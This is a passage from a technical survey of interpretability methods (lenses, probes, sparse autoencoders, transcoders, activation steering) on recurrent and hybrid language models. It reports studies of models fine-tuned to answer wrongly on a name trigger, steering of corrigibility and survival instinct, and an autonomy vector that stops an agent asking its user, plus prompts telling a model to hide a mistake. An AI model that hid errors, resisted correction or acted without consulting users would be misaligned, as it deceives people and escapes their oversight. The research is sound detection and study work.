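*Shallow Encoding Emits Deep Memories* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), part of a project on faster inference, reports that the logit lens also predicted next tokens poorly on five production hybrids, including Kimi-Linear, Nemotron-3.5-Lightning and Nemotron-3.5-Super. At 63% to 89% of the depth, the KL divergence between the lens's probabilities and the model's final ones was 6.8 to 11.1 nats per token. At 6.8 nats, the lens's probabilities for the tokens the model favours are too low by a factor of about 900, as a geometric average. Giving every token in a 150,000-token vocabulary equal probability would produce a divergence of at most 11.9 nats.

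The same vectors contained most of the information the later layers needed from the prompt, although the unembedding could not convert it into a prediction. When Ma and colleagues fed the vectors directly into the parts of the later layers that compute keys, values and state updates, for every prompt token except the last, the model's predictions changed by less than 0.1 nats per token.

These figures do not show that recurrence makes the logit lens worse, since all five models are hybrids. Two of them divide the residual stream into four, so the lens formula needs changes before it applies to them. A trained translator might remove much of the gap.

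### Probing models trained to answer wrongly

A lens shows only what a vector implies about the next token, but researchers can use a probe to look for any property they have examples of, including the correct answer to a question that the model answers wrongly. Paulo and colleagues tested this with "quirky" models, which Mallen and Belrose had introduced for transformers in 2023.

They fine-tuned a separate copy of Mamba 2.8B on each of eleven yes-or-no tasks, including sentiment, science questions and arithmetic. Each model learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it contained "Bob". They did the same with their comparison transformer, BTLM-3b-8k. They then trained probes on the residual vectors from easy Alice prompts and tested them on hard Bob prompts. A probe that passes this test recovers the correct answer in a context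 where the model gives a wrong one, and on harder questions than those it was trained on.

The seven probe types differ in how they choose a direction and whether they need labelled examples:

- Logistic regression fits the weighted sum of the vector's entries that best predicts the label.
- Difference in means, also called mass-mean probing, takes the direction from the average "false" vector to the average "true" one.
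- Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) is similar but also corrects for how the entries vary together.
- Logistic regression and difference in means each have a second version that uses contrast pairs, in which the same question appears once with each possible answer.
- Contrast-consistent search (CCS) needs no labels. It looks for a direction that assigns the two halves of a contrast pair probabilities that add up to one.
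- Contrastive representation clustering (CRC) also needs no labels and takes the main direction along which the differences within pairs vary.

Paulo and colleagues scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random true example above a random false one. They measured transfer on examples where Alice's and Bob's answers differ, so a score of 1 means the probe's ranking matches the truth, 0 means it matches Bob's errors, and 0.5 is chance level. The table gives the average score over the eleven tasks for six of the seven types, at the earliest layer where the probe was informative.

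| Probe | Training prompts | Mamba 2.8B | BTLM-3b-8k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Easy Alice | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Difference in means | Easy Alice | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| LDA | Easy Alice | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | Easy Alice | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| CCS | Easy Alice | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| CRC | Easy Alice | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| CCS | Alice and Bob | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| CRC | Alice and Bob | 0.69 | 0.66 |

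Their main table lists 0.52 for logistic regression on contrast pairs in BTLM, which is probably a copying error. The results for individual tasks in the appendix average 0.71, and 0.52 is the score for squaring, the last task in the row. The lower figure would wrongly suggest that Mamba has a large advantage.

The probes did slightly better on Mamba in every row but one, where the two models tied. One model of each kind is too few to show that recurrent models are easier to probe, but the result is good evidence that the method works on at least one recurrent model. These averages combine tasks with very different scores. Across all the probes, Mamba averaged 0.92 on sentiment but only 0.50 on squaring and on modular addition, and BTLM's scores on these tasks were almost identical. For modular addition, there may have been little knowledge to find, since the Mamba model itself scored only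 0.59 on hard Alice prompts. This explains the low squaring score less well, because the model scored 0.77 on that task.

The two unsupervised methods, CCS and CRC, had the same weaknesses in both architectures. On questions about capitals and hemispheres, they scored between 0.48 and 0.66, while logistic regression scored between 0.79 and 0.90. When the training data mixed Alice and Bob prompts, CCS fell almost to chance, but CRC lost only 0.02. CCS probably fell because Bob's systematic errors are as consistent as the truth, and it uses no labels that could distinguish the two.

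Paulo and colleagues also tried to detect Bob prompts without fitting the detector to any. For each prompt, they collected the probe's outputs from all layers into a vector v. They computed the mean μ and covariance Σ of these vectors on easy Alice prompts and measured how unusual a new prompt was by its Mahalanobis distance, √((v − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (v − μ)). This time the transformer, BTLM, did better than Mamba. The AUROC for telling hard Bob prompts from hard Alice prompts was between 0.81 and 0.85 on BTLM and between 0.76 and 0.82 on Mamba, depending on the probe. With logistic regression, the largest gap was on natural language inference, where BTLM scored 1.00 and Mamba 0.60.

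### What a probe at one position can miss

The Bob experiment tests for information that the model uses immediately, to answer the question with its next token. The layers can therefore be expected to write that information into the stream at that position. An instruction that matters only several sentences later may be absent from the stream there, even though the recurrent state holds it.

A successful probe at one position shows that a property can be read from the vector there. It does not show what else the state contains, or whether the state is consistent with the probe's result. It also does not show whether the model uses the probe's direction, since adding a predictive direction to the stream may fail to steer behaviour.

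Probing every position helps, but probes can still miss a value that a layer computes in its state, such as the parity in Steifer's task, until the layer writes that value to the residual stream.

Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, show that the recurrent state can matter for behaviour that a safety researcher might want to probe. They gave Qwen3.5-4B and Falcon-H1-3B a context with an instruction such as "answer only in French", then kept only the KV cache or only the recurrent state before adding a question. With the state alone, the models followed the instruction 70% to 80% as often as with both. With the cache alone, they followed it about 1% of the time, although they could still name the requested language when asked. A probe that found "French" in the vectors at the instruction's tokens would thus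 have found information that the model can report, but not the memory that made it answer in French. Afendulev and colleagues tested how each memory affects behaviour and left training probes on them to future work.

Reading the recurrent state directly is one way to fill the gap. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, found that a Jacobian lens for the state of a 2.7-billion-parameter Mamba-2 recovered intermediate concepts better than three lenses on the residual stream in all six groups of tasks.

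### Probes on hybrid models

Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) provide the most closely controlled comparison in *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures*. They trained a transformer and several hybrids from scratch on the same data, each with 18 layers and about 100 million non-embedding parameters. The hybrids used attention in every odd-numbered layer. In three of them, the even-numbered layers were recurrent and used Gated DeltaNet, Mamba-2 or Lightning Attention, a simpler design whose state decays at a fixed rate.

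Each of their 10,000 prompts had one of eight numbers hidden in about 16,000 tokens of distracting text and ended with a question about the number. For every layer, they trained a logistic-regression probe to identify the number from the residual vector at the last token, using 80% of the prompts for training and the rest for testing. The table gives the probes' accuracy in per cent at selected layers. Guessing would give 12.5%.

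| Model | Layer 8 | Layer 9 (attention) | Layer 10 | Layer 11 (attention) | Layer 12 | Layer 13 (attention) | Layer 17 (attention) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 16.5 | 47.7 | 95.3 | 92.8 | 92.3 | 89.6 | 74.9 |
| Gated DeltaNet hybrid | 27.1 | 74.4 | 63.8 | 60.0 | 58.1 | 77.5 | 55.6 |
| Lightning hybrid | 23.0 | 67.0 | 64.5 | 89.1 | 80.2 | 82.2 | 63.4 |
| Mamba-2 hybrid | 13.8 | 16.7 | 15.1 | 61.7 | 53.6 | 78.2 | 35.8 |

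In the hybrids, the large gains came at attention layers, and accuracy usually fell at the recurrent layers between them. This matches the jump at an attention layer in Qwen3.5-9B. Accuracy also declined towards the last layer in every model. In the Mamba-2 hybrid, it fell from 78.2% to 35.8% over the last four layers, so probing only the last layer would miss the higher accuracy.

The probes read only the stream at the last token, so they cannot show whether the recurrent states also held the number. In a second experiment, Qiao and colleagues reset the recurrent states so that each covered only the previous 2,000 to 3,000 tokens. The models' predictions on long documents hardly changed, but limiting attention to about 2,000 tokens made them much worse. The states in these models therefore held little distant information that the models used. Larger hybrids may differ, because Qiao and colleagues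 removed the short convolutions and gave Mamba-2 a state dimension of only 16 to keep the models the same size. Nemotron-3.5-Lightning has a state dimension of 128.

*S0 Tuning* (Young, 2026) tested whether a probe could predict if Qwen3.5-4B, a widely used hybrid, would solve programming problems from HumanEval, a set of 164 short coding tasks. Young took the residual vector at the last token of the prompt, reduced it to 64 dimensions and trained a logistic-regression probe with five-fold cross-validation. The best layer reached an AUROC of 0.905, compared with 0.930 for the same kind of probe on the recurrent state. Young treats this difference as descriptive only. The residual stream already contained a strong signal of whether the model would succeed before it had written any code.

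## Splitting the residual stream into features with sparse autoencoders

A probe can find only a property that the researcher thought to look for, whereas a sparse autoencoder (SAE) doesn't need labels or a list of properties. Researchers call each direction in the SAE's learned dictionary a feature and work out afterwards what it stands for, usually by reading the texts that activate it most.

### How training works

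An SAE has an encoder, which turns a residual vector x into a list z with one activation per feature, and a decoder, which turns z back into an approximation x̂ of the original vector. Yap (2026), in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, gives the formulas for the common top-k version:

z = TopK(ReLU(W_enc (x − b)))

x̂ = W_decᵀ z + b

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. TopK keeps the k largest activations and sets the rest to zero. Each row of W_dec is the direction of one feature, and b is a learned vector that centres the data. For the middle layers of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, Yap used 16,384 features for vectors of 2,048 entries, with k = 64. The decoder therefore rebuilt each vector from b and at most 64 directions.

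Training takes five steps:

1. Run the language model on ordinary text and save the residual vector after one chosen layer at every token position.
2. Shuffle vectors from many documents together, because vectors from the same document resemble each other.
3. Encode each vector and keep the k largest activations.
4. Decode the result to get x̂.
5. Adjust W_enc, W_dec and b to reduce the squared distance between x and x̂. An extra loss term helps to revive "dead" features, which never activate.

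Suppose the stream has two entries, b is zero, and the dictionary has the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The encoder uses the same directions to compute activations, so the vector (3, 4) produces the activations 3, 4 and 5. With k = 1, the SAE keeps only the 5 and rebuilds the vector exactly, since 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4). Without the direction (0.6, 0.8), it would keep the 4 and return (0, 4). A dictionary with more directions than the vector has entries can represent a common combination as a single feature.

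None of these steps uses the layer that produced the vectors. The language model's weights stay fixed, and training sends no gradients through it. *DLM-Scope* (2026), which applies SAEs to diffusion language models, treats each token position as a separate training example, so the SAE receives no information about neighbouring tokens. The only new choice was which vectors to collect, since diffusion models process partly masked text, and the project trained one SAE on masked positions and another on unmasked ones.

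However, an SAE will return a dictionary for almost any large set of vectors, so successfully training one on a recurrent model proves little. A harder test is whether the features it finds resemble those found in a transformer.

### Matching features between Pythia and Mamba

In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) compared Pythia-160M, a transformer, with Mamba-130M. Both models have residual vectors of 768 entries, use the same tokenizer and were trained on the Pile. Wang and colleagues trained an SAE with 24,576 features after every layer, 12 for Pythia and 24 for Mamba. These SAEs used an older design that penalises the sum of the activations instead of keeping a fixed number of them.

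They then ran both models on a million tokens of text and recorded every feature's activations. For each Pythia feature i, they searched all layers of Mamba for the feature j whose activations followed it most closely:

ρ_i = max_j corr(v_i, m_j)

Here v_i and m_j are the lists of activations over the million tokens, and corr is the Pearson correlation, which equals 1 if one list rises and falls in exact proportion to the other.

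The best of several hundred thousand candidates will correlate somewhat by chance, so the score has to be judged against reference points. In a random SAE with the same number of features and the same sparsity, the average best correlation would exceed 0.196 less than 1% of the time. Wang and colleagues also set two upper reference points by matching Pythia's features with those of a second Pythia trained from a different random seed, and with those of a second set of SAEs trained on the original Pythia.

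The average best correlation was 0.681 for Mamba, 0.725 for the second Pythia and 0.806 for the second set of SAEs. Retraining the SAEs alone lowered the score by 0.194 from a perfect 1, while switching from the second Pythia to Mamba lowered it by only 0.044. The true effect of architecture may be slightly larger, because Mamba has twice as many SAEs to search for a match.

The small gap held up when Wang and colleagues varied the experiment:

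| Setting | Mamba | Second Pythia | Second set of SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | 0.681 | 0.725 | 0.806 |
| Computer code as the test text | 0.745 | 0.782 | 0.806 |
| OpenWebText as the test text | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Twice as many features | 0.701 | 0.733 | 0.795 |
| Top-k SAEs | 0.643 | 0.680 | 0.726 |
| Models with 2.8 billion parameters | 0.792 | 0.847 | 0.878 |

Individual neurons matched much less well. The average best correlation between Pythia's MLP neurons and Mamba's activations after the SiLU function was 0.291, compared with 0.078 for a random baseline. The published figures show a weak resemblance, although Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) described the neurons in the preprint as having almost no similarity.

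Matching features also appeared at similar relative depths. A feature from layer l of Pythia usually had its best match near layer 2l of Mamba. For example, a feature for the phrase "more or less" appeared in layer 6 of Pythia and its match in layer 12 of Mamba. This is expected, since each Pythia layer adds to the residual stream twice and each Mamba layer adds once.

The results for RWKV were weaker. The average was 0.61 when Wang and colleagues looked for Pythia's features in RWKV-169M, and 0.49 when they looked for RWKV's features in Pythia. They suggest that SAE training or some unknown factor may explain the lower scores. Without a second RWKV model or a second set of RWKV SAEs for comparison, it is hard to say how much of the drop comes from the architecture.

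### Why simple features match best

Most features with a correlation close to 1 are very simple and activate on a single token, such as a punctuation mark, a digit or a word ending. Both models receive the same tokens, and each vector starts as the embedding of the current token, so any two competent language models would probably share many such features. More than a quarter of Pythia's features had a match above 0.95, but this is weak evidence that the two models represent complex ideas in the same way.

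Features for broader themes usually had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. In one pair with a correlation of 0.355, the Pythia feature responded to kinds of intellectual works, such as hymns and treatises, and the Mamba feature responded to long words about books, videos and events. The two features share a theme but respond most strongly to different examples, so a low correlation can mean either that Mamba lacks the feature or that it has a similar one.

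To test this pattern, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o rate each feature's complexity from 1 to 4, based on the ten texts that activated it most. More complex features had lower correlations with both Mamba and the second Pythia, so they subtracted each feature's correlation with the second Pythia from its correlation with Mamba to remove the effect of complexity. The difference was smaller than 0.05 for more than 60% of features and lay between −0.23 and 0.07 for 90%.

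This comparison supports the claim that the two architectures learn largely the same features, including many complex ones. It is less suited to finding features unique to one architecture. Wang and colleagues could not identify any, because their measure cannot distinguish a missing feature from an imprecise match. Features with correlations below about 0.2 were mostly uninterpretable, and some may be artefacts of SAE training.

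### Qwen-Scope

Wang and colleagues' models were small, and none combined attention with recurrence. The largest public test on hybrids is *Qwen-Scope* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a collection of SAEs that Alibaba's Qwen team released in May 2026. It covers three attention-only Qwen3 models and four hybrid Qwen3.5 models.

| Model | Mixing layers | Layers with SAEs | Features per SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
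| Qwen3-1.7B | Attention only | All 28 | 32K |
| Qwen3-8B | Attention only | All 36 | 64K |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Attention only | All 48 | 32K or 128K |
| Qwen3.5-2B | Hybrid | All 24 | 32K |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Hybrid | All 32 | 64K |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Hybrid | All 64 | 80K |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Hybrid | All 40 | 32K or 128K |

Deng and colleagues trained every SAE with the same top-k recipe, setting k to 50 or 100, and did not need a special version for recurrent layers. Almost all the SAEs finished training with a negligible number of dead features. The main difficulty they mention is residual vectors with unusually large norms, which they filtered out to keep training stable. These vectors appeared most often in Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B, both of which use only attention.

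Qwen-Scope thus settles the least demanding question about transfer, whether the method runs on hybrids at all. Its demonstrations do much less to show that the resulting features are as useful as a transformer's:

| Use of the SAE features | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Steering the language or style of an answer | Qwen3 | Two worked examples |
| Detecting toxic text | Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-8B | F1 score above 0.90 in English |
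| Choosing topics for synthetic safety data | Qwen3-8B | Safety accuracy of 77.75%, compared with 72.00% for untargeted synthetic data |
| Fine-tuning against unwanted switches of language | Qwen3, Gemma-2, Llama-3.1 | Switches to Chinese in Qwen3-1.7B fell from 0.81% to 0.22% of answers |
| Reinforcement learning against endless repetition | Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-30B-A3B | Less repetition than with ordinary reinforcement learning |
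| Estimating how redundant a benchmark is | Not named | Rank correlation of about 0.85 with redundancy measured from model scores |

None of the five demonstrations that name their models uses a hybrid. Repeating some of them on Qwen3.5 would take little work. The toxicity detector, for example, needs no further training once the SAE exists. Deng and colleagues picked up to ten features that were active more often in toxic texts than in clean ones, and labelled a new text toxic if any of these features was active at any token. A researcher could use the published SAEs to run the same test on Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B and compare the scores, although the two models differ in training as well as architecture.

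Neuronpedia (2026), a website for browsing SAE features, hosts the features for layer 31 of the hybrid Qwen3.5-27B. Visitors can look through them but cannot yet run the model on their own text there.

### SAEs after recurrent and attention layers

Yap trained nine SAEs on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, eight of them in pairs. Each pair covers a Gated DeltaNet layer and the attention layer directly after it, with the same settings for both:

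| Depth | Gated DeltaNet layer | Attention layer | Features | k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 6 | 7 | 8,192 | 128 |
| Early-middle | 14 | 15 | 16,384 | 96 |
| Middle | 22 | 23 | 16,384 | 64 |
| Late | 34 | 35 | 16,384 | 64 |

The ninth SAE, at layer 21, tests whether a layer's position within a group of recurrent layers matters. Each SAE was trained on 200 million tokens of conversations and tool use. Training all nine took about 72 GPU-hours, so a single researcher can run such experiments.

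This design could show whether an SAE reconstructs the stream better after one type of layer than after the other, but Yap does not report reconstruction errors. The evidence that both kinds of SAE work is only indirect. For each of five behavioural traits, such as autonomy and persistence, Yap compared the features' activations on prompts meant to bring out the trait and prompts meant to suppress it, and chose the SAE with the largest average difference. The chosen SAEs were at Gated DeltaNet layers for three traits and at attention layers for two. Linear probes on the chosen features explained 79% to 87% of the variance in the labels at the Gated DeltaNet layers and 56% to 74% at the attention layers. Since each probe predicted a different trait, these figures do not show that one layer type has better features. Adding some of the directions to the stream also changed the model's behaviour.

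Even with reconstruction errors, a researcher could learn little about the two mixing mechanisms from the pairs. An SAE trained after layer 23 describes the whole running sum, including the output of layer 22, and attention at layer 23 may contribute only a small part of that sum. Comparing the mechanisms would require training SAEs on each mixing layer's output before the model adds it to the stream.

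### Features of the recurrent state

Like a lens or a probe, a residual SAE cannot represent any part of the state that the layer has not yet written to the stream, no matter how large its dictionary is.

Researchers cannot fill this gap by inserting residual features into the state, because the two have different shapes. In Gated DeltaNet, the layer writes a matrix β_t k_t v_tᵀ for each token, the product of a key and a value, while a residual feature is a single vector. Adding the feature to the layer's input changes the write, but the change also depends on the rest of the input, which helps determine the key, the value and the gate.

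*WriteSAE* (Young, 2026) therefore trained SAEs on the state itself and gave every dictionary entry the form of a write, the product of one column vector and one row vector. For Qwen3.5-0.8B, each entry takes 256 numbers, compared with 16,384 for an unrestricted matrix of the same size. An unrestricted entry could also blend several writes, making it harder to tell whether it can replace any one of them.

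To test the entries, Young replaced the model's own write at a token with the most active dictionary entry and let the model continue. For comparison, he also deleted the write without replacing it. Replacement kept the final predictions closer to the original ones than deletion did at 92.4% of 4,851 positions in three layers. The median KL divergence from the original predictions was about 2.7 times as large after deletion as after replacement at layer 9, but only about 1.4 times as large at layers 1 and 17. A version adapted to Mamba-2, whose writes have a different form, beat deletion at 88.1% of 2,500 positions in a 370-million-parameter model.

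The same recipe failed on one head of the larger Qwen3.5-4B. The replacement beat deletion only 48% of the time, no better than chance, even though the SAE reconstructed the state more accurately than the small model's did. Accurate reconstruction therefore doesn't guarantee that a model's later layers will treat a dictionary entry like the original, which is a reason to test residual SAEs on hybrids by intervention too. Young also found that after retraining the SAE from another random seed, fewer than 1% of the entries pointed in nearly the same direction as before.

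### Transcoders for Mamba

SAEs describe the vectors before and after a layer, but not how the layer turns one into the other. Transcoders, designed to address this, resemble SAEs but learn to predict a layer's output from its input instead of reconstructing the input. Their features therefore stand for steps the layer carries out, such as adding a direction for "hungry" when the input is about food.

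In a transformer, researchers usually train transcoders to imitate MLP blocks. Pure Mamba models have no separate MLP blocks, so the blog post *Mambacoders find interpretable Mamba feature circuits* trains each transcoder to imitate a whole Mamba layer. Tracing a connection between features in different layers then works as it does in a transformer. The contribution of an earlier feature to a later one at the same token is

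contribution = z_j (e_i · d_j)

where z_j is the earlier feature's activation, d_j is the direction it adds to the stream, and e_i is the direction that the later feature's encoder reads. The formula depends only on the residual stream.

A transcoder that reads only the current token's vector can imitate an MLP block more easily than a Mamba layer, because an MLP block uses only that vector, while a Mamba layer also draws on earlier tokens. In the earlier toy example, changing the first input from 10 to 20 would double the output at token 4, from 7.29 to 14.58, without changing the input at token 4. A transcoder that reads only token 4 must produce the same output in both cases. It can imitate the layer well only where the current residual vector already indicates what the state contains.

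To trace a feature back to earlier tokens, the post uses Mamba's recurrence to calculate how much each token contributed through each channel. It treats the short convolution and the output gate as rescaling, which the author calls a "brute approximation". This is reasonable for the gate, which multiplies each channel separately. But the convolution combines four neighbouring tokens, and rescaling credits all of its output to one of them. This could matter because Wang and colleagues found that Mamba-130M relies on the convolution to combine neighbouring tokens when it continues a repeated sequence.

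The post demonstrates the method on a four-layer Mamba model trained on short children's stories. Given the prompt "I'm so", the model predicts words such as "excited". If a sentence about eating toast comes first, it predicts "hungry", and a feature in one of the transcoders activates strongly. Artificially activating this feature on the short prompt also changes the top prediction to "hungry". The tracing method leads back to the word "eat". This is good evidence that the feature affects the prediction, but it is one example from a very small model, and the post does not report how accurately the transcoders approximate their layers.

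Most large hybrids would need different methods for different parts of the model. In Qwen3.5 models, a standard transcoder could imitate the separate MLP or mixture-of-experts blocks without the problem that arises in Mamba. The recurrent layers would still need a method that follows information from one token to another.

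## Steering behaviour by adding vectors to the residual stream

Steering tests whether a model uses a feature or a probe direction. An experimenter adds the direction to the residual stream while the model runs and checks whether the model's behaviour changes.

### Contrastive activation addition

Turner and colleagues introduced activation addition in 2023, and Rimsky and colleagues soon developed a widely used version, contrastive activation addition (CAA). It computes the steering vector from pairs of prompts that differ in the behaviour of interest:

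1. Write multiple-choice questions with two answers, one of which shows the behaviour. In one example, the model must say whether it consents to a change that would make it use more slang. Each question appears twice, once followed by the letter of each answer.
2. Run the model on both versions and record the residual vector x_ℓ at the answer letter for every layer ℓ.
3. Subtract the averages: v_ℓ = mean(x_ℓ with the behaviour) − mean(x_ℓ without it).
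4. While the model answers new questions, add the vector at one layer: x_ℓ ← x_ℓ + m v_ℓ. The multiplier m sets the strength, and a negative m pushes away from the behaviour.
5. Measure how much the probability of the behaviour changes, and repeat for other layers and multipliers.

The subtraction removes whatever the two versions have in common. If the average vectors are (3, 5) with the behaviour and (1, 5) without it, the steering vector is (2, 0), and the shared 5 disappears.

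### Mamba and RWKV compared with transformers

Paulo and colleagues applied CAA, with multipliers from −3 to 3, to seven behaviours: coordination with other AIs, corrigibility, hallucination, myopic reward, survival instinct, sycophancy and refusal. Before the test, they fine-tuned Mamba 2.8b, BTLM-3b and RWKV-v5 7b on the same chat data. They compared RWKV with Llama-2-7b-chat, which Meta had already tuned for chat.

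Steering worked on all four models and had the greatest effect in the middle layers. The largest change in probability was about 0.15 for Mamba (on survival instinct) and about 0.2 for BTLM (on hallucination). Sycophancy and refusal hardly changed in some of the models. RWKV responded less strongly than Llama on several behaviours. Its response usually followed the sign of the multiplier across layers, while Llama's sometimes reversed as the multiplier grew.

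Paulo and colleagues expected recurrent models to be easier to steer because their states are compressed, but the results don't show that they are either easier or much harder to steer. For each multiplier, they reported the layer with the largest effect, which favours models with erratic responses and may exaggerate Llama's lead. The comparison of Mamba with BTLM is more reliable because both models were pretrained on the same data.

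### Steering an agent that runs on a hybrid model

Yap tested whether steering could change what a hybrid model does over several steps. The model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, acted as an agent that could run code, search the web, read and write files, or ask the user a question. Yap gave it 50 tasks under each of 36 conditions, one of which had no steering, for a total of 1,800 runs.

The steering vectors came from Yap's linear probes on SAE features, one for each of the five traits, not from a mean difference. The SAE's decoder converted each probe's weights w into a direction in the residual stream:

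v = W_decᵀ w

The steering vector v is the sum of the feature directions, each multiplied by its probe weight. With the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8) from the earlier SAE example, weights of 2, 0 and −1 give v = (2, 0) − (0.6, 0.8) = (1.4, −0.8). Yap added v to the stream instead of changing the features inside the SAE, where the top-k step would discard any change to a feature that stayed outside the k largest.

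Without steering, 78% of the model's tool calls were questions to the user. The autonomy vector, applied at layer 22 to every token with a multiplier of 2, reduced questions from 1.04 to 0.12 per task and raised other tool calls from 0.30 to 2.10. The increase in other tool calls had a Cohen's d (the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual results) of 1.01, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.60 to 1.43. With steering, almost half of the model's tool calls ran code, which it had never done without steering.

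A multiplier of 3 had a similar effect (d = 1.04), but at 5 and 10 the model made no tool calls in any task and stopped asking the user questions. A researcher who counted only questions would mistake this broken model for a fully autonomous one.

The same problem affects Yap's broader claim that all five vectors mainly move the model along a single axis, from deferring to the user to acting independently. At a multiplier of 2, the vectors for persistence and risk calibration raised the autonomy score more than the autonomy vector did (d = 1.29, compared with 0.94). But the score counts a run as autonomous whenever the model asks no question, even if it does nothing, and Yap found that these two vectors mostly suppressed tool calls without replacing them.

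Yap did not test CAA on the same tasks, so it is unclear whether using an SAE produced better vectors than CAA's mean difference would have.

### A probe that predicts but does not steer

Yap's probes for tool-use eagerness and risk calibration used the same SAE at layer 21 and explained almost the same share of the variation in their labels (R² of 0.792 and 0.795). Their directions were nearly orthogonal, with a cosine similarity of −0.017.

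Only the tool-use vector increased tool calls other than questions. At a multiplier of 3, it raised them from 0.30 to 4.00 per task, although d was only 0.39 because the counts varied widely. The risk vector did not increase these calls under any condition (d = 0.00 at best), and in 70% of tasks the model made no tool calls.

A direction can predict a behaviour without causing it. Suppose prompts that encourage risk set both entries of a two-entry vector to 1, cautious prompts set both to 0, and later layers read only the first entry. A probe on the second entry would identify the type of prompt perfectly, but changing that entry would have no effect on behaviour.

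The risk vector suppressed tool calls, so Yap goes too far in calling the risk direction causally inert. Counting tool calls could also miss other changes, such as a greater willingness to try unfamiliar approaches. But the comparison does show that a researcher cannot predict from R² alone which direction will steer the model. The same could happen in a transformer, since the explanation does not depend on recurrence.

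### Steering the prompt or the answer

Yap also applied the autonomy vector to the prompt alone, during prefill, and to the generated tokens alone, during decoding:

| Steered tokens | Multiplier | Questions per task | Other tool calls per task | d for other tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1.04 | 0.30 | – |
| Generated only | 1 | 0.80 | 0.42 | 0.13 |
| Generated only | 2 | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.02 |
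| Prompt only | 1 | 1.52 | 1.04 | 0.47 |
| Prompt only | 2 | 0.24 | 1.16 | 0.61 |
| All | 1 | 1.46 | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| All | 2 | 0.12 | 2.10 | 1.01 |

Neither decoding-only condition differed significantly from no steering, but with 50 tasks per condition, the experiment could easily have missed a true effect of d = 0.3. Yap concludes that the model decides during prefill whether to ask or act, and that the recurrent state of the Gated DeltaNet layers carries the decision forward.

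The experiment does not show that the recurrent state is responsible, because steering the prompt also changes the attention caches. Five of the 17 layers after layer 22 use attention, and they store keys and values computed from the steered vectors. The generated text could also contribute to the effect. The model computes its first output token from the vector at the end of the prompt, so the answer starts without steering in the decoding-only condition. The rest of the answer may then continue from that start.

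If recurrence were the reason decoding-only steering fails, such steering should work much better in a model without recurrent layers. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) made the measurements needed to test this in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, although they were studying a different question. They steered Llama-3.3-70B, which uses only attention, and Qwen3.6-27B. They do not mention that Qwen3.6-27B is a hybrid, but its model card lists three Gated DeltaNet layers for every attention layer.

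Herbster and colleagues tested three ways of steering a model whose malicious system prompt told it either to hide a mistake it had made or to treat a distressed user dismissively. Another model scored the honesty or compassion of the answers from 0 to 100. The fixed method adds the same vector to every token. The other two methods first compute a token's position along the steering direction, ρ = x · v̂, where v̂ has length one. They intervene only if ρ is below a boundary b that separates good training examples from bad ones. The target method adds (s − ρ) v̂, which moves the token to a chosen position s. The mirror method adds 2m(b − ρ) v̂, which reflects the token across the boundary when m = 1.

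The table shows how many points each method added to the unsteered score at its best settings.

| Trait and method | Llama, all tokens | Llama, generated only | Qwen3.6, all tokens | Qwen3.6, generated only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty, fixed | 51 | 14 | 49 | 14 |
| Honesty, target | 53 | 18 | 35 | 16 |
| Honesty, mirror | 38 | 18 | 23 | 8 |
| Compassion, fixed | 53 | 37 | 51 | 40 |
| Compassion, target | 50 | 37 | 57 | 38 |
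| Compassion, mirror | 46 | 37 | 58 | 38 |

With the fixed method, Llama's honesty score rose from 24 to 75 when Herbster and colleagues steered all tokens, but to just 38 when they steered only the generated ones. The hybrid's score rose from 31 to 80 with all tokens steered and to 45 with only the generated ones. Across the three methods, steering only the generated tokens kept 35% of the honesty gain from steering all tokens in Llama and 36% in the hybrid. For compassion, it kept 74% and 70%.

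Decoding-only steering was weaker in both models, by almost the same proportion, and the trait mattered far more than the architecture. Herbster and colleagues suggest that steering the prompt weakens the malicious instruction before the model starts to answer, which could happen with either kind of memory. Llama and Qwen3.6 also differ in size and training, so recurrence could still have a small effect. But the comparison shows that a recurrent state isn't necessary for prompt steering to work better.

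Yap may have found no effect during decoding because the steering was too weak. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) reports the multiplier at which most answers from a Gemma and a LLaMA model became corrupted. For Gemma, the multiplier was 3 when all tokens were steered, 5 when only the prompt was steered and 50 when only the output was steered. For LLaMA, the multipliers were 3, 5 and 80. The same multiplier therefore has a much weaker effect when applied only to the output, where Yap tried only 1 and 2.

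Steering only a few tokens can also have a lasting effect in attention-only models. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, steered Qwen3 and OLMo 3 models for one to five tokens, starting at the last token of the prompt. This often had much of the same effect as steering throughout the answer, and did less damage to general ability. It still influenced how the models formatted a final answer after long reasoning. Zhu and Zhu could not tell whether the altered vectors or the generated text sustained the effect.

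A researcher could test which memory carries the steering effect in a hybrid by steering the prompt and then, before decoding, replacing either the attention caches or the recurrent states with unsteered ones. Afendulev and colleagues separated the two memories in a similar way for written instructions and found that the recurrent state mattered much more than the attention cache for following them. This makes Yap's explanation plausible for hybrids, but it still needs such a test with steering vectors.

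### How long one push lasts

Although both kinds of memory can carry a push, they preserve it differently. Suppose an experimenter steers a single token, and a recurrent layer keeps a fraction r of its state at each later token. After n tokens, the share of the push left in the state is rⁿ:

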